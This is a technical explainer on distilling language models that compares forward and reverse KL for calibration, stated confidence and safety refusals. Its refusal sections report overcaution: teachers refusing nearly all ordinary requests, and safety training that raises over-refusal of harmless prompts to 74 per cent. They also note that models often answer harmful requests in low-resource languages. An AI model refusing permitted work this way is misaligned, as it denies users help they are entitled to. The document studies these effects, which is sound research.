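The probabilities a student gives to individual tokens, whole responses and final answers can differ widely from one another and from the confidence it states. A student that gives each token in a 200-token response a probability of 0.99 gives the whole response a probability of only 0.13. Yet all its responses might reach the same answer and end with "Confidence: 1.0".

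Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped into bins by confidence, with each bin weighted by its number of answers. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence in an answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better for both. The table shows three students that each get six out of ten questions right.

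| Student's confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% on every question | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 60% on every question | 0 | 0.24 |
| 90% on five questions (all right), 30% on five (one right) | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The student whose confidence is always 60 per cent has a perfect ECE, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The student that varies its confidence has a worse ECE but a much better Brier score. Ma and colleagues also warn that ECE can fall just because accuracy rises. If the student whose confidence is always 100 per cent improved from six right answers out of ten to eight, its ECE would halve with no change in its confidence.

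### What forward KL guarantees

Forward KL has a natural link to calibration because the log loss is strictly proper. Suppose a word follows a certain context 70 per cent of the time, and the student gives it probability r. The average loss is

−0.7 log r − 0.3 log(1 − r)

When the true frequency is 0.7 and the student gives probability r, the expected log loss is −0.7 ln r − 0.3 ln(1 − r). This is 0.69 at r = 0.5, 0.61 at r = 0.7 and 0.76 at r = 0.9. It is lowest at r = 0.7, so the student does best by giving the true frequency. Many reasonable-looking losses lack this property. The average absolute error, 0.7(1 − r) + 0.3r, is lowest at r = 1, so it would train the student to be certain.

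A student with limited capacity gets a weaker guarantee. At a stationary point of forward KL, slightly rescaling all the student's scores does not reduce the loss to first order, which is the condition behind the entropy identity. This rules out a student that is too sure in every context or too unsure in every context.

However, errors in different contexts can cancel. Suppose a student chooses between two tokens. In half its contexts, it gives one token a probability of 90 per cent when the true frequency is 80 per cent, and in the other half it gives it 70 per cent when the true frequency is 96 per cent. This student meets the condition even though its ECE is 0.18.

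The guarantee also covers only the training text. A student that has memorised its training answers can meet the condition and still be just as confident on new prompts, where it is often wrong.

Good calibration on individual steps does not extend to whole answers. If a solution has 50 steps, and the student is 99 per cent sure of each but right 98 per cent of the time, its implied confidence in the whole solution is 61 per cent, but its accuracy is only 36 per cent. Forward KL also trains the student to match the demonstrators, whether or not they are right. If demonstrators give the same wrong answer to a question 80 per cent of the time, most of a perfect imitator's samples will agree on that answer.

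Stated confidence has the weakest link to accuracy. The loss treats "Confidence: 0.9" like any other text, so the student learns to predict the number the demonstrator would write, regardless of how likely its own answer is to be correct.

### Why reverse KL favours likely tokens

*Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* traces overconfidence under reverse KL to the tokens the student gets wrong. The analysis singles out a target token, which has probability qₘ under the student and pₘ under the teacher, and splits the divergence into two parts:

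KL(q‖p) = (reverse KL between "target" and "anything else") + (1 − qₘ) × D

Here D is the reverse KL among the other tokens, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. The student can shrink the last term by learning the right proportions among them, which lowers D. It can also shrink the term without learning those proportions by raising qₘ, which lowers the factor in front of D.

Raising the target's score leaves the proportions among the other tokens unchanged. The gradient of the last term with respect to that score is therefore −qₘ(1 − qₘ)D. This is negative whenever D is above zero, so training keeps pushing the target up even when qₘ already equals pₘ. The rest of the loss pushes back once qₘ is too high, and the two forces balance when

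student's odds on the target = teacher's odds × e^D

The demonstrator answers "blue" 60 per cent of the time, "grey" 39 per cent and "green" 1 per cent. If the student has to give "grey" and "green" equal probabilities, D is 1.16 and the best student under reverse KL answers "blue" 83 per cent of the time. Under forward KL, the gradient for "blue" is q − p, so the best student matches the demonstrator's 60 per cent.

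This force acts on every token, not just the most likely one. Under reverse KL, a token to which student and teacher assign the same probability has a gradient of −q × KL(q‖p). The force on a matched token with a probability of 60 per cent is therefore 60 times as strong as on one with a probability of 1 per cent.

The paper's remedy, diversity-aware reverse KL (DRKL), replaces the factor 1 − qₘ with a constant, set to 0.5 in the main experiments. With this change, raising the target token's probability no longer reduces the penalty for errors among the other tokens. In the colour example, "blue" would return to 60 per cent.

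In the paper's experiments on following instructions, the average confidence of the student's predictions was 0.75 with forward KL and 0.91 with reverse KL, which was higher than the teacher's. DRKL reduced this overconfidence and improved average Rouge-L for all three pairs of models:

| Teacher and student | Forward KL | Reverse KL | DRKL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 32 billion to 4 billion parameters | 25.7 | 27.3 | 27.7 |
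| Llama 3.2, 3 billion to 1 billion | 22.9 | 26.7 | 27.1 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion to 1.3 billion | 20.9 | 21.1 | 23.1 |

Changing the weight of the last term while keeping the factor 1 − qₘ did not produce the same gain, which suggests that the gain came from closing the shortcut. But the shortcut explains only a small part of the loss of variety. The share of distinct word pairs in the output was 0.755 with forward KL, 0.601 with reverse KL and 0.622 with DRKL, so DRKL recovered about a seventh of the difference between forward and reverse KL.

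These results measure confidence but not calibration. An average confidence of 0.91 would be correct for a student that was right 91 per cent of the time.

### Why MiniLLM was better calibrated

Gu and colleagues measured calibration and found that their reverse KL method improved it. They asked LLaMA models to label the sentiment of sentences (SST2) and to answer yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), and used the probabilities of the label words as the models' confidence.

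| Model | SST2 accuracy | SST2 ECE | BoolQ accuracy | BoolQ ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 93.0% | 0.025 | 74.5% | 0.356 |
| Forward KL to the teacher | 84.7% | 0.191 | 63.5% | 0.682 |
| SFT on teacher answers | 66.5% | 0.243 | 62.8% | 0.681 |
| MiniLLM | 89.7% | 0.099 | 67.8% | 0.502 |

At least 0.317 of the forward KL student's ECE of 0.682 on BoolQ must come from underconfidence. Overconfidence could contribute at most 0.365, the share of answers the student got wrong, and only if it had been certain of every answer.

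Gu and colleagues suspect that leakage under forward KL causes the poor calibration. Leakage could make a student underconfident, because probability that leaks onto other words is no longer on "Yes" or "No". Making such a student more confident would improve its calibration.

The finding is compatible with the DRKL results because reverse KL can raise confidence in both settings, moving it closer to accuracy on short labels and above the teacher's confidence on open-ended text.

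MiniLLM's advantage may also have other causes. It trained on the student's own text, and its extra next-token loss on ordinary text raised average accuracy on these two tests from 74.3 to 78.8 per cent. Higher accuracy can lower ECE by itself. On SST2, MiniLLM's accuracy was 5.0 percentage points higher than the forward KL student's. That gain alone, with confidence unchanged, would lower ECE by at most 0.05, about half the observed difference. On BoolQ, the same calculation accounts for about a quarter.

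### Correcting tokens the student is sure of

Reverse KL can also be slow to correct a student that is already too confident. Cao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation*, studied the common form of on-policy distillation that uses only the token the student sampled. If the student gives that token probability q and the teacher gives it p, the gradient for its score is

(1 − q) × log(q/p)

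The first factor shrinks towards zero as the student becomes certain. If q is 0.95 and p is 0.80, the gradient is only 0.009. In the main experiment, about 72 per cent of sampled tokens had a probability above 0.9 but contributed only 2.4 per cent of the total gradient.

Cao and colleagues replaced this loss with one that treats each sampled token as a yes-or-no event, either this token or any other. For a fixed sample, minimising the new loss is the same as minimising forward KL between the teacher's and student's probabilities for that event. The gradient becomes q − p, which is 0.15 in the example. The share from tokens above 0.9 rose to 46.5 per cent.

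The gradient on a single sampled token exaggerates the difference between the losses. If there are only two possible tokens, the student draws the unlikely one 5 per cent of the time, and the usual loss makes a large correction each time. Averaged over both tokens, the gradient that lowers the likely token's probability is 0.074 under the usual loss and 0.15 under the new one. The usual loss therefore corrects overconfidence about half as strongly, and nearly 90 per cent of its correction comes from draws of the unlikely token.

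The new loss raised average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems from 44.4 to 51.8 per cent with a 4-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student. Two more training seeds gave nearly the same gain, but the gain for three other pairs of models was only 1.0 to 2.1 points. The advantage remained when Cao and colleagues scaled the new loss down so that its initial gradient was no larger than that of the usual loss. Students trained with the new loss also gave fewer tokens a probability above 0.9, even when all the models scored the same text.

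To test whole answers, Cao and colleagues sampled eight responses to each problem in MATH500. They took the most common final answer as the prediction and its share of the responses as the confidence. The new loss gave higher accuracy and lower ECE than the usual one. Both methods train on the student's own text, so this comparison is better evidence about the effect of the loss than MiniLLM's figures. It still doesn't show how much of the fall in ECE came from better confidence estimates rather than higher accuracy.

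### Learning stated confidence from a teacher that has seen the answer

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, studied the confidence that models state in words after self-distillation. The student answers a question and writes a number for its confidence. Reverse KL trains the student to match the privileged teacher on every token, including the number. The paper proves three propositions about this arrangement:

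- **Information gap:** If the hidden information helps to predict whether an answer is right, no function of the prompt alone can equal the teacher's probability of success. The best prediction in squared error is the student's own success rate, and some error always remains.
- **Lower entropy:** On average, the teacher's responses are less varied than responses predicted from the prompt alone. The difference is the mutual information between the response and the hidden information. The paper argues that reverse KL then makes the student's predictions too sharp.
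- **Optimism:** Developers choose hidden information that helps, so the teacher succeeds more often than the student. A level of confidence that suits the teacher is therefore too high for the student.

In the information-gap result, the hidden information is only extra evidence about the same answers. If a worked solution also lets the teacher write better answers, the optimism result applies, and even the teacher's average probability of success is too high for the student.

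The remedy, calibration-aware on-policy distillation (CaOPD), changes the student's confidence target to the share of its own responses that are correct. It calculates this share by sampling and checking eight responses, then uses it to replace the confidence figure in both the student's response and the teacher's hidden information. Training continues with the same reverse KL loss.

Zhang and colleagues found that fewer than eight samples left the student overconfident. With one sample, the target is always 0 or 1. A student that is right 60 per cent of the time would be trained on "1.0" more often than "0.0", so "1.0" would become its most likely output.

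The table shows results for Qwen3-8B with SDFT, a form of self-distillation that gives the teacher a demonstration of the correct answer. The gap is average stated confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points.

| Task | Training | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Gap | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | None | 31.0% | 0.897 | +58.7 | 0.587 | 0.559 |
| Science questions | SDFT | 49.1% | 0.972 | +48.1 | 0.486 | 0.477 |
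| Science questions | SDFT with CaOPD | 50.0% | 0.382 | −11.8 | 0.266 | 0.281 |
| Using software tools | None | 64.7% | 0.971 | +32.4 | 0.324 | 0.328 |
| Using software tools | SDFT | 67.6% | 0.996 | +32.0 | 0.321 | 0.320 |
| Using software tools | SDFT with CaOPD | 70.6% | 0.699 | −0.7 | 0.228 | 0.242 |

In Zhang and colleagues' results, self-distillation narrowed the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, though they describe it as making overconfidence worse. They tested two models on two tasks with two methods of self-distillation. Stated confidence rose in all eight cases, but accuracy rose by more.

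Self-distillation made stated confidence less informative in some cases. On the tool task, the chance that a right answer received a strictly higher confidence score than a wrong one fell from 0.396 to 0.085, because the student wrote "1.0" almost every time. CaOPD raised that chance to 0.555.

CaOPD made less difference on science questions when the base method was SDPO, in which the teacher sees a correct solution that the student found. SDPO's accuracy was already 80.6 per cent, much closer to its stated confidence of 93.5 per cent. CaOPD lowered ECE from 0.157 to 0.141 and left accuracy almost unchanged at 80.3 per cent. A reinforcement-learning method that penalised poor Brier scores reached an ECE of 0.143, but its accuracy was only 65.8 per cent.

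The evidence is mixed for the paper's further claim that CaOPD teaches a general skill of judging confidence. A student trained on tool use and tested on science questions had an ECE of 0.358, compared with 0.599 for SDFT, but its stated confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A student trained on science questions and tested on tool use was still overconfident, with an average stated confidence of 0.954 and an accuracy of 64.7 per cent.

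Zhang and colleagues also tested twelve leading models available in early 2026 on the science questions, and concluded that greater capability does not eliminate overconfidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated an average confidence of 99.7 per cent but was right 71.9 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.6's average confidence matched its accuracy at 83.8 per cent, and GPT-5.2 stated an average confidence of 60.8 per cent and was right 63.3 per cent of the time. The comparison is weak evidence about distillation, because the models differ in many other ways.

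### The divergence or the teacher?

Zhang and colleagues did not train a forward KL student, so their results cannot show how much the direction of KL matters. The averaging rule suggests that the direction matters little for stated confidence. If the teacher writes "Confidence: 1.0" whatever the hidden solution is, either direction teaches the student to write it too, just as either can teach the student to drop "Wait".

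The CaOPD experiments support this explanation. In the tool task, the demonstration given to the SDFT teacher ended with "Confidence: 1.0". CaOPD changed that figure and the one in the student's response but kept reverse KL, and the gap fell from 32.0 points to −0.7.

The direction of the KL divergence matters more for the probability of the answer itself. Suppose a student cannot tell several situations apart, and "yes" is correct in 70 per cent of them. The teacher can tell them apart and gives the right answer with probability 0.99. The best forward KL student says "yes" 70 per cent of the time, which is well calibrated, while the best reverse KL student says it 86 per cent of the time. If the teacher's probability is 0.999, the reverse KL figure rises to 94 per cent and the forward KL figure stays at 70. This overconfidence requires both reverse KL and a teacher that is nearly certain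 in every situation.

The same reasoning limits what we can conclude from the lower-entropy proposition. A student trained with forward KL averages over the hidden information, so its predictions can be less sharp than the teacher's.

Overconfidence can also grow without a teacher. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers, and tested it on the 2024 AIME problems. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the part of ECE from bins where confidence exceeded accuracy rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Their remedy, like CaOPD, gives the confidence statement its own target, which is based partly on the share of sampled responses that were correct. Across five mathematics benchmarks, ECE fell from 0.435 in the original model to 0.128, while accuracy matched ordinary GRPO's.

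## Refusal and over-refusal

A single refusal, such as "I can't help with that", works for thousands of harmful requests, so a student too small to write the teacher's answers can still copy its refusals word for word, just as the block-stacking robot could copy the human's failures. Learning when to refuse is harder. The right choice depends on the request, whereas the choice to abstain for lack of knowledge depends on what the student knows.

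### Decided in the first few words

A model's first few tokens usually determine whether it refuses. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) took 500 responses that Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, gave to harmful requests. At each token, they compared the model's predictions with and without an instruction to refuse. The difference, measured by averaging KL divergence in both directions, peaked within the first 10 tokens and faded after about the 30th. It was largest at words that open a helpful answer, such as "Sure", "Here" and "Certainly", and at formatting marks that open a structured document.

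Refusals also use a small vocabulary. Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, searched for the tokens that a refusing model favours most over the original model. At the first position, they found words like "I", "Sorry" and "Unfortunately". When they extended the search by a few tokens, they also found reasons for refusing, such as "illegal" and "harmful". They then trained students on just 50 such tokens.

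An error in how often the student refuses has little effect on a loss averaged over a whole response. If the teacher begins a refusal 1 per cent of the time and the student does so 10 per cent of the time, the forward KL at the first token is 0.07. Spread over a 500-token answer, that is only 0.00014 per token, although the student refuses ten times as often as the teacher. Fu and colleagues similarly criticise SFT for giving the opening words no more weight than any others.

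### What each direction predicts

The usual descriptions of the two KL directions suggest opposite effects. Forward KL penalises a student for never refusing where the teacher sometimes does, so it should spread some refusal to harmless prompts. Reverse KL favours the teacher's more likely response, so it should make likely refusals nearly certain and eliminate unlikely ones.

The choice of divergence changes a student's refusal rate only when the student has some limitation, and the effect depends on the limitation. If a teacher refuses a borderline prompt 30 per cent of the time and the student can match that rate, it will do so under either divergence. The table shows the best student's refusal rate when the teacher refuses 30 or 70 per cent of the time.

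| The student's limitation | Loss | Teacher refuses 30% | Teacher refuses 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Either direction | 30% | 70% |
| It must always respond in the same way | Reverse KL | 0% | 100% |
| It cannot tell which borderline prompts the teacher refuses | Forward KL | 30% | 70% |
| It cannot tell which borderline prompts the teacher refuses | Reverse KL | 14% | 86% |
| It cannot copy the teacher's answers well | Forward KL | 30% | 70% |
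| It cannot copy the teacher's answers well | Reverse KL over whole responses | 54% | 86% |

In the textbook case, the student must either always answer or always refuse, a restriction no language model has. If the teacher answers 70% of the time and refuses 30% of the time, the student's reverse KL is log(1/0.7) = 0.36 if it always answers and log(1/0.3) = 1.20 if it always refuses. Minimizing reverse KL therefore makes it always answer.

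A more realistic case is a student that confuses similar prompts. Suppose the teacher refuses three in ten borderline prompts 99 per cent of the time and the other seven 1 per cent of the time, but the student cannot distinguish between them. By the averaging rule, forward KL gives the student the arithmetic mean, so it refuses every prompt 30 per cent of the time, including the seven in ten that the teacher nearly always answers. Reverse KL gives the normalised geometric mean, which lowers the rate to 14 per cent.

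If the teacher firmly refuses seven of the ten instead, reverse KL raises the student's refusal rate from 70 to 86 per cent, so the student refuses more of the harmless prompts in the group. Reverse KL reduces over-refusal only when harmless prompts outnumber the harmful ones they resemble. That reduction also makes the student less safe, because a student that refuses 14 per cent of a group of prompts it cannot tell apart refuses only 14 per cent of the harmful ones.

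The last two rows describe a student that copies refusals perfectly but writes poor answers. Refusing lets it avoid the penalty for those answers, so reverse KL amplifies an unlikely refusal instead of dropping it. If the reverse KL between the student's and teacher's answers is D, the best student's odds of refusing are the teacher's odds multiplied by e^D. The same formula governs overconfidence in a target token. The table uses a D of 1, but a gap of 0.01 per token over 500 tokens makes D equal to 5. A teacher's refusal rate of 30 per cent then becomes 98 per cent in the student.

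As with "I don't know", the usual token-level losses remove this effect, so a student trained with them would keep the teacher's 30 per cent refusal rate. In practice, any difference more likely comes from confusion between prompts.

### A direct test of over-refusal

Fu and colleagues compared the two directions in a form of on-policy self-distillation they call OPSA. The teacher is a frozen copy of the student with an extra instruction. For harmful prompts, the instruction is to respond only with a refusal, and for harmless ones, it is to help and not refuse. The student receives only the prompt, so the "harmful" or "harmless" label is privileged information, and the averaging rule applies to prompts whose labels the student can't infer.

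The researchers trained three versions of Qwen3-0.6B, one with forward KL, one with reverse KL and one with an equal mix of the two, keeping everything else the same. Each score is an average over three rounds of sampling from a single trained model. They measured over-refusal on XSTest, whose 250 harmless prompts contain words or topics associated with harm, and on WildBenign, the harmless part of a larger safety benchmark. The harmfulness score is an average across three benchmarks of harmful requests.

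| Share of responses | Before training | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals on XSTest | 3.20% | 9.87% | 7.60% | 5.20% |
| Refusals on WildBenign | 0.20% | 10.63% | 9.37% | 7.62% |
| Average over-refusal | 1.70% | 10.25% | 8.49% | 6.41% |
| Average harmfulness | 65.90% | 11.83% | 13.55% | 15.42% |

Forward KL produced the most over-refusal and the least harm, followed by reverse KL and then the mix, which had the least over-refusal and the most harm. These results fit the prediction that forward KL causes more over-refusal and less harm than reverse KL when the student confuses a few harmful prompts with many harmless ones.

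The equal mix's result does not fit the example with ten similar prompts, where the best refusal rate for an equal mix must lie between the two pure optima because both halves of the loss push the rate back toward that range from outside it. The mix may have fallen outside the range because training had not converged, as Fu and colleagues used the model saved after the first pass over the data in all three cases. The result could also be due to chance, since the gap between forward and reverse KL on XSTest is about six prompts out of 250, and a single training run cannot show how much such scores vary.

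The three students were almost equally good overall. Fu and colleagues combine five benchmarks into one score. Forward KL comes first with 88.8, followed by reverse KL with 88.5 and the mix with 88.2, because three of the five benchmarks measure harm. With equal weight on harm and over-refusal, the mix comes first, but all three score between 89.0 and 89.1. In this experiment, the choice of divergence changed the balance between safety and helpfulness but didn't improve the trade-off much. Fu and colleagues prefer the mix because false refusals are the failure that users notice most.

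Changing the teacher had a larger effect than changing the divergence. In a separate experiment with the same model, Fu and colleagues compared a mild refusal instruction with the strict one. Under the strict instruction, harmful responses on one benchmark fell from 73.0 to 5.1 per cent, while refusals on WildBenign rose from 0.3 to 23.5 per cent. In their results, over-refusal rose on both harmless benchmarks for all three models they tested, although they describe the safety gain as having no matching rise. The size of the rise varied greatly with the number of harmless prompts in the training set.

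Models trained with OPSA also over-refused less than models trained with SFT on their own refusals. Across five models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the average over-refusal rate was 7.0 per cent with OPSA and 9.9 per cent with SFT, although for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 it was higher with OPSA (11.9 per cent, compared with 4.6 per cent). The two methods differ in the source of the training text as well as in the divergence.

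### A test that favours reverse KL

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite order for safety. Many models refuse a harmful request in English but answer it in a language with less training data, such as Javanese. In the paper's method, the teacher sees the request in both English and the target language and is told to reason in English before replying. The student sees the request only in the target language and learns from the teacher's predictions on text the student generates.

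The table shows failure rates on two sets of harmful requests, averaged over ten languages. Lower is safer.

| Model and test | Forward KL | JS | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | 12.79% | 10.85% | 10.04% |
| Qwen3-8B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 9.53% | 8.02% | 7.62% |
| Llama 3 8B, MultiJail | 2.67% | 2.38% | 2.03% |
| Llama 3 8B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 3.84% | 2.62% | 1.78% |

Reverse KL was safest in all four comparisons, and JS came second in each. However, Qin and colleagues did not report how often these students refused harmless prompts. A student that refused everything in fluent sentences would score zero, the best possible result, on both tests, so the results cannot show whether reverse KL taught better judgement or just more refusal. The reverse KL students kept their scores on multilingual tests of knowledge and arithmetic, which rules out blanket refusal, but those questions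 do not resemble harmful requests.

The failure rate also counts invalid responses, which are incoherent or irrelevant. Qwen3-8B writes poor Swahili, and on MultiJail 61 per cent of its Swahili responses under reverse KL were invalid, while only 7 per cent were unsafe. Those invalid responses account for 6.1 of the 10.04 points in its average failure rate, so part of reverse KL's advantage over forward KL could come from more coherent text. Most of Llama 3's failures are unsafe responses, so its results are better evidence about safety.

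Token weighting mattered as well as the direction of the KL divergence. Qin and colleagues' method gives extra weight to tokens where the teacher is confident and the student gives the teacher's first choice a low probability. For Llama 3 on MultiJail, adding these weights to reverse KL lowered the failure rate from 3.33 to 2.03 per cent, a drop about twice as large as the difference between forward and reverse KL.

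### Why the two studies might disagree

Forward KL gave the safest student in Fu and colleagues' experiment and the least safe in Qin and colleagues'. The averaging rule may explain this difference. Qin and colleagues trained only on queries from a safety benchmark, so a safe reply or a refusal was the usual response among prompts the student could not tell apart. Reverse KL amplifies the usual response, as when it raised 70 per cent to 86. Fu and colleagues mixed harmful and harmless prompts and told the teacher to help with the harmless ones. Refusal could then be less common among similar prompts, in which case reverse KL would reduce it.

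If this is right, Qin and colleagues' reverse KL students should also refuse more harmless prompts than their forward KL students. An experiment could check this by training students with each direction of KL, varying the proportion of harmless prompts in the training data, and measuring both kinds of error.

The students also differed in how safe they were before training. Qwen3-0.6B gave harmful responses to about two-thirds of harmful requests, whereas Qin and colleagues' two models did so for about a fifth. Reverse KL does little to raise the probability of a response the student almost never gives, so forward KL would make an unsafe student safer much faster, which matters when training stops after one pass. Qin and colleagues' token weights partly make up for this weakness in reverse KL, because they are largest where the student gives too little probability to the teacher's preferred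 token.

The published figures fit both explanations, but neither study was designed to distinguish between them. The models also differ more than tenfold in size.

### The argument for reverse KL in safety training

Developers of safety methods often choose reverse KL without testing the alternative. In *PolicyAlign*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue for it because a safe student only has to avoid responses that break the rules, not reproduce every reasonable response its teacher might give. Reverse KL penalises rule-breaking responses heavily because a teacher that follows the rules rarely writes them.

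The argument works for clearly harmful requests, which the teacher nearly always refuses. But reverse KL penalizes whatever the teacher rarely does, and a cautious teacher may rarely answer prompts that sound alarming but are harmless. Reverse KL would then strengthen the over-refusal.

PolicyAlign gives the teacher a written safety policy before it responds and trains the student to behave the same way without the policy. The table shows the share of harmless XSTest prompts that each model answered in full.

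| Model | Original | Policy in the prompt | SFT on safe demonstrations | PolicyAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 92.0% | 68.8% | 73.2% | 90.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 94.4% | 85.2% | 81.6% | 88.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 96.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% | 90.4% |

PolicyAlign refused fewer harmless prompts than SFT for every model and gave fewer unsafe responses on average. Wu and colleagues see this as evidence that the student learned the intent of the policy. The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of reverse KL, though, because the SFT demonstrations came from a different model and SFT does not train on the student's own text. A forward KL version of PolicyAlign would have isolated the effect of KL direction.

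The column for models with the policy in the prompt is more informative, because those models started training with the same input as the teacher. The students over-refused less than their teachers would have. Wu and colleagues generated only instructions that violate the policy and trained for just 50 steps, so the teacher's excessive caution on harmless prompts was never part of the loss.

### A teacher that refuses everything

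SafeSteer shows the same effect in an extreme form. Li and colleagues built each teacher by taking the difference between a model's internal activations on harmful and harmless instructions and adding it to the model's activations at every token. The teachers refused 95 to 100 per cent of 805 ordinary instructions. When asked for an easy way to clean a showerhead, one teacher replied that cleaning it was neither recommended nor safe.

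The students did not pick up this habit. They refused 1.2 to 4.0 per cent of the same instructions, depending on the model, compared with 1.4 to 2.2 per cent for the original models. This is largely because they trained for only one pass over 100 prompts, all harmful. Ordinary instructions are also an easy test. XSTest, which includes safe prompts with alarming words, would be more likely to reveal over-refusal.

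Li and colleagues chose reverse KL because they expected it to steer the student towards a single, explicit way of refusing. To test that choice, they switched to forward KL, and all four models scored lower on mathematics and programming, by 0.8 to 4.3 points under greedy decoding. These scores measure side effects of safety training, not which direction teaches refusal better or causes more over-refusal.

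The restriction to 50 tokens also makes the comparison unfair to forward KL. Li and colleagues sum q log(q/p) over only those tokens, and the result is no longer a divergence. If the student can put the remaining probability on other tokens, the sum is lowest when it gives each of the 50 tokens 1/e, about 37 per cent, of the teacher's probability. A student at that optimum would be less likely to refuse than its teacher, even on the training prompts.

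When restricted to the 50 refusal tokens, the forward KL sum of p log(p/q) keeps falling as q, the student's probability for those tokens, rises. The loss is lowest when the student puts all its probability on them, however little the teacher gives them. This cannot happen when the sum covers the full vocabulary, because raising the probability of some tokens lowers that of others the teacher also uses. Li and colleagues say their forward KL version changes only the direction, which implies that it kept the restriction. The damage to mathematics may therefore come from the incomplete sum rather than from forward KL itself.

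### How much depends on the data

The choice of training prompts can change over-refusal far more than the direction of KL did in OPSA. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) tried to teach Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political propaganda or targeted persuasion but still answer factual questions about the same election. They trained it on its own refusals of harmful political prompts, with the standard SFT loss.

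Refusals of harmful political prompts rose from 9.5 to 84.8 per cent. Refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts with alarming words also rose, from 2 to 74 per cent, although the training was not meant to affect them. Unsafe responses on three general benchmarks fell from 26.3 to 0.14 per cent, but that figure does not measure how often the model refused harmless prompts.

SafeSteer and PolicyAlign also trained only on harmful prompts, but did not cause anything like this. López-Ávila and colleagues used about 40,000 prompts and up to twelve passes, while SafeSteer used 100 prompts and one pass. Their loss also trained the student on fixed refusals, whereas the other two methods trained it on its own text. None of the three losses penalised the student for refusing harmless prompts, so how much refusal spread to those prompts depended on how far training went and how the student generalised.

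Adding harmless prompts with helpful responses provides that penalty. For these examples, López-Ávila and colleagues used forward KL to keep the student close to the original model, so the direction of KL is the same in every comparison below.

| Change in the training data | Prompts tested | Over-refusal before | Over-refusal after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on political refusals alone | XSTest | 2.0% | 74.0% |
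| Replace another model's helpful responses with the student's own | XSTest | 15.2% | 5.2% |
| The same replacement, with some borrowed refusals in the data | XSTest | 25.2% | 4.4% |
| Add pairs of similar harmful and harmless prompts | Harmless half of new pairs | 32.9% | 4.2% |

When the researchers instructed the model to refuse each harmful prompt, it failed to refuse about 20 per cent of them. One remedy was to borrow a generic refusal that the model had written for a different prompt. In the runs that used another model's helpful responses, over-refusal was 25.2 per cent with these borrowed refusals and 15.2 per cent without them. The difference nearly vanished when the helpful responses came from the student itself. López-Ávila and colleagues caution that not all their datasets match closely enough to identify a cause.

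The pairs in the last row directly address the confusion between similar prompts. The two prompts in each pair share a topic but differ in what the user wants, so the student has to distinguish them to lower its loss on both. Once it can, it no longer has to use one refusal rate for both, and the difference between the arithmetic and geometric means disappears. The improvement came with a modest drop in refusals on the harmful half of the new pairs, from 91.9 to 87.7 per cent.

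## Objectives that combine the two directions

A student model with limited capacity tends to end up too spread out under forward KL and too narrow under reverse KL, so many developers combine the two. They can fix the balance with a single weight or let it vary from token to token.

### Generalised Jensen-Shannon divergence

The generalised Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the demonstrator and the student with a mixture of the two. A weight λ between 0 and 1 sets the demonstrator's share:

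m = λp + (1 − λ)q

JS_λ = λ KL(p‖m) + (1 − λ) KL(q‖m)

Ordinary JS has λ = ½. As λ approaches 0, the mixture approaches the student, and the expression divided by λ approaches forward KL. As λ approaches 1, the mixture approaches the demonstrator, and the expression divided by 1 − λ approaches reverse KL. When λ is exactly 0 or 1, the formula gives zero for every student, so implementations use the corresponding KL instead.

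Changing the weight λ doesn't move generalised JS evenly between forward and reverse KL. In the example with three colours, the spread student is closer to the demonstrator under forward KL, while the narrow student is closer under reverse KL. Under generalised JS, the spread student is still slightly closer at λ = 0.9 (0.031 against 0.032), but the narrow student is closer by λ = 0.95.

Any weight λ above 0 also limits the penalty for leaving out outcomes that the demonstrator produces. The mixture gives every outcome at least λ times the demonstrator's probability, so no log-ratio in KL(p‖m) can exceed log(1/λ). This limit is 0.69 at λ = ½ and 4.6 at λ = 0.01, while forward KL has no limit.

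### Why a short run can mislead

Zucchet and Linderman tested weights λ from 0.001 to 0.99 in their toy model. Early in training, the student's entropy fell smoothly as λ rose. After 40,000 steps, it fell abruptly as λ rose, so two similar weights could produce students with very different entropies. With a larger λ, the task has to be harder for the student to end up with more entropy than its teacher. Raising λ on a given task can therefore move the student's entropy from above the teacher's to below it.

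Their longest runs on school mathematics fit this pattern but don't confirm it. They tested five weights spaced 0.25 apart, and entropy differed most between 0 and 0.25. That interval is too wide to show whether the change was sudden. Each student also trained on its own text, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Still, a developer who chooses λ from a short run should check the student's entropy again in the long one.

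### Forward KL only where the teacher is unsure

In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026), Jin, Min and colleagues keep reverse KL at every token and add forward KL at some of them:

1. The student writes a response to each problem.
2. At every position, the teacher supplies its probability for the student's token, the entropy of its prediction and its 16 most likely tokens.
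3. The loss at every token includes an estimate of reverse KL, based on the token the student sampled.
4. Where the teacher's entropy is above 0.8, the loss also includes forward KL over the teacher's 16 tokens. An entropy of 0.8 is equivalent to an even choice between about 2.2 tokens.

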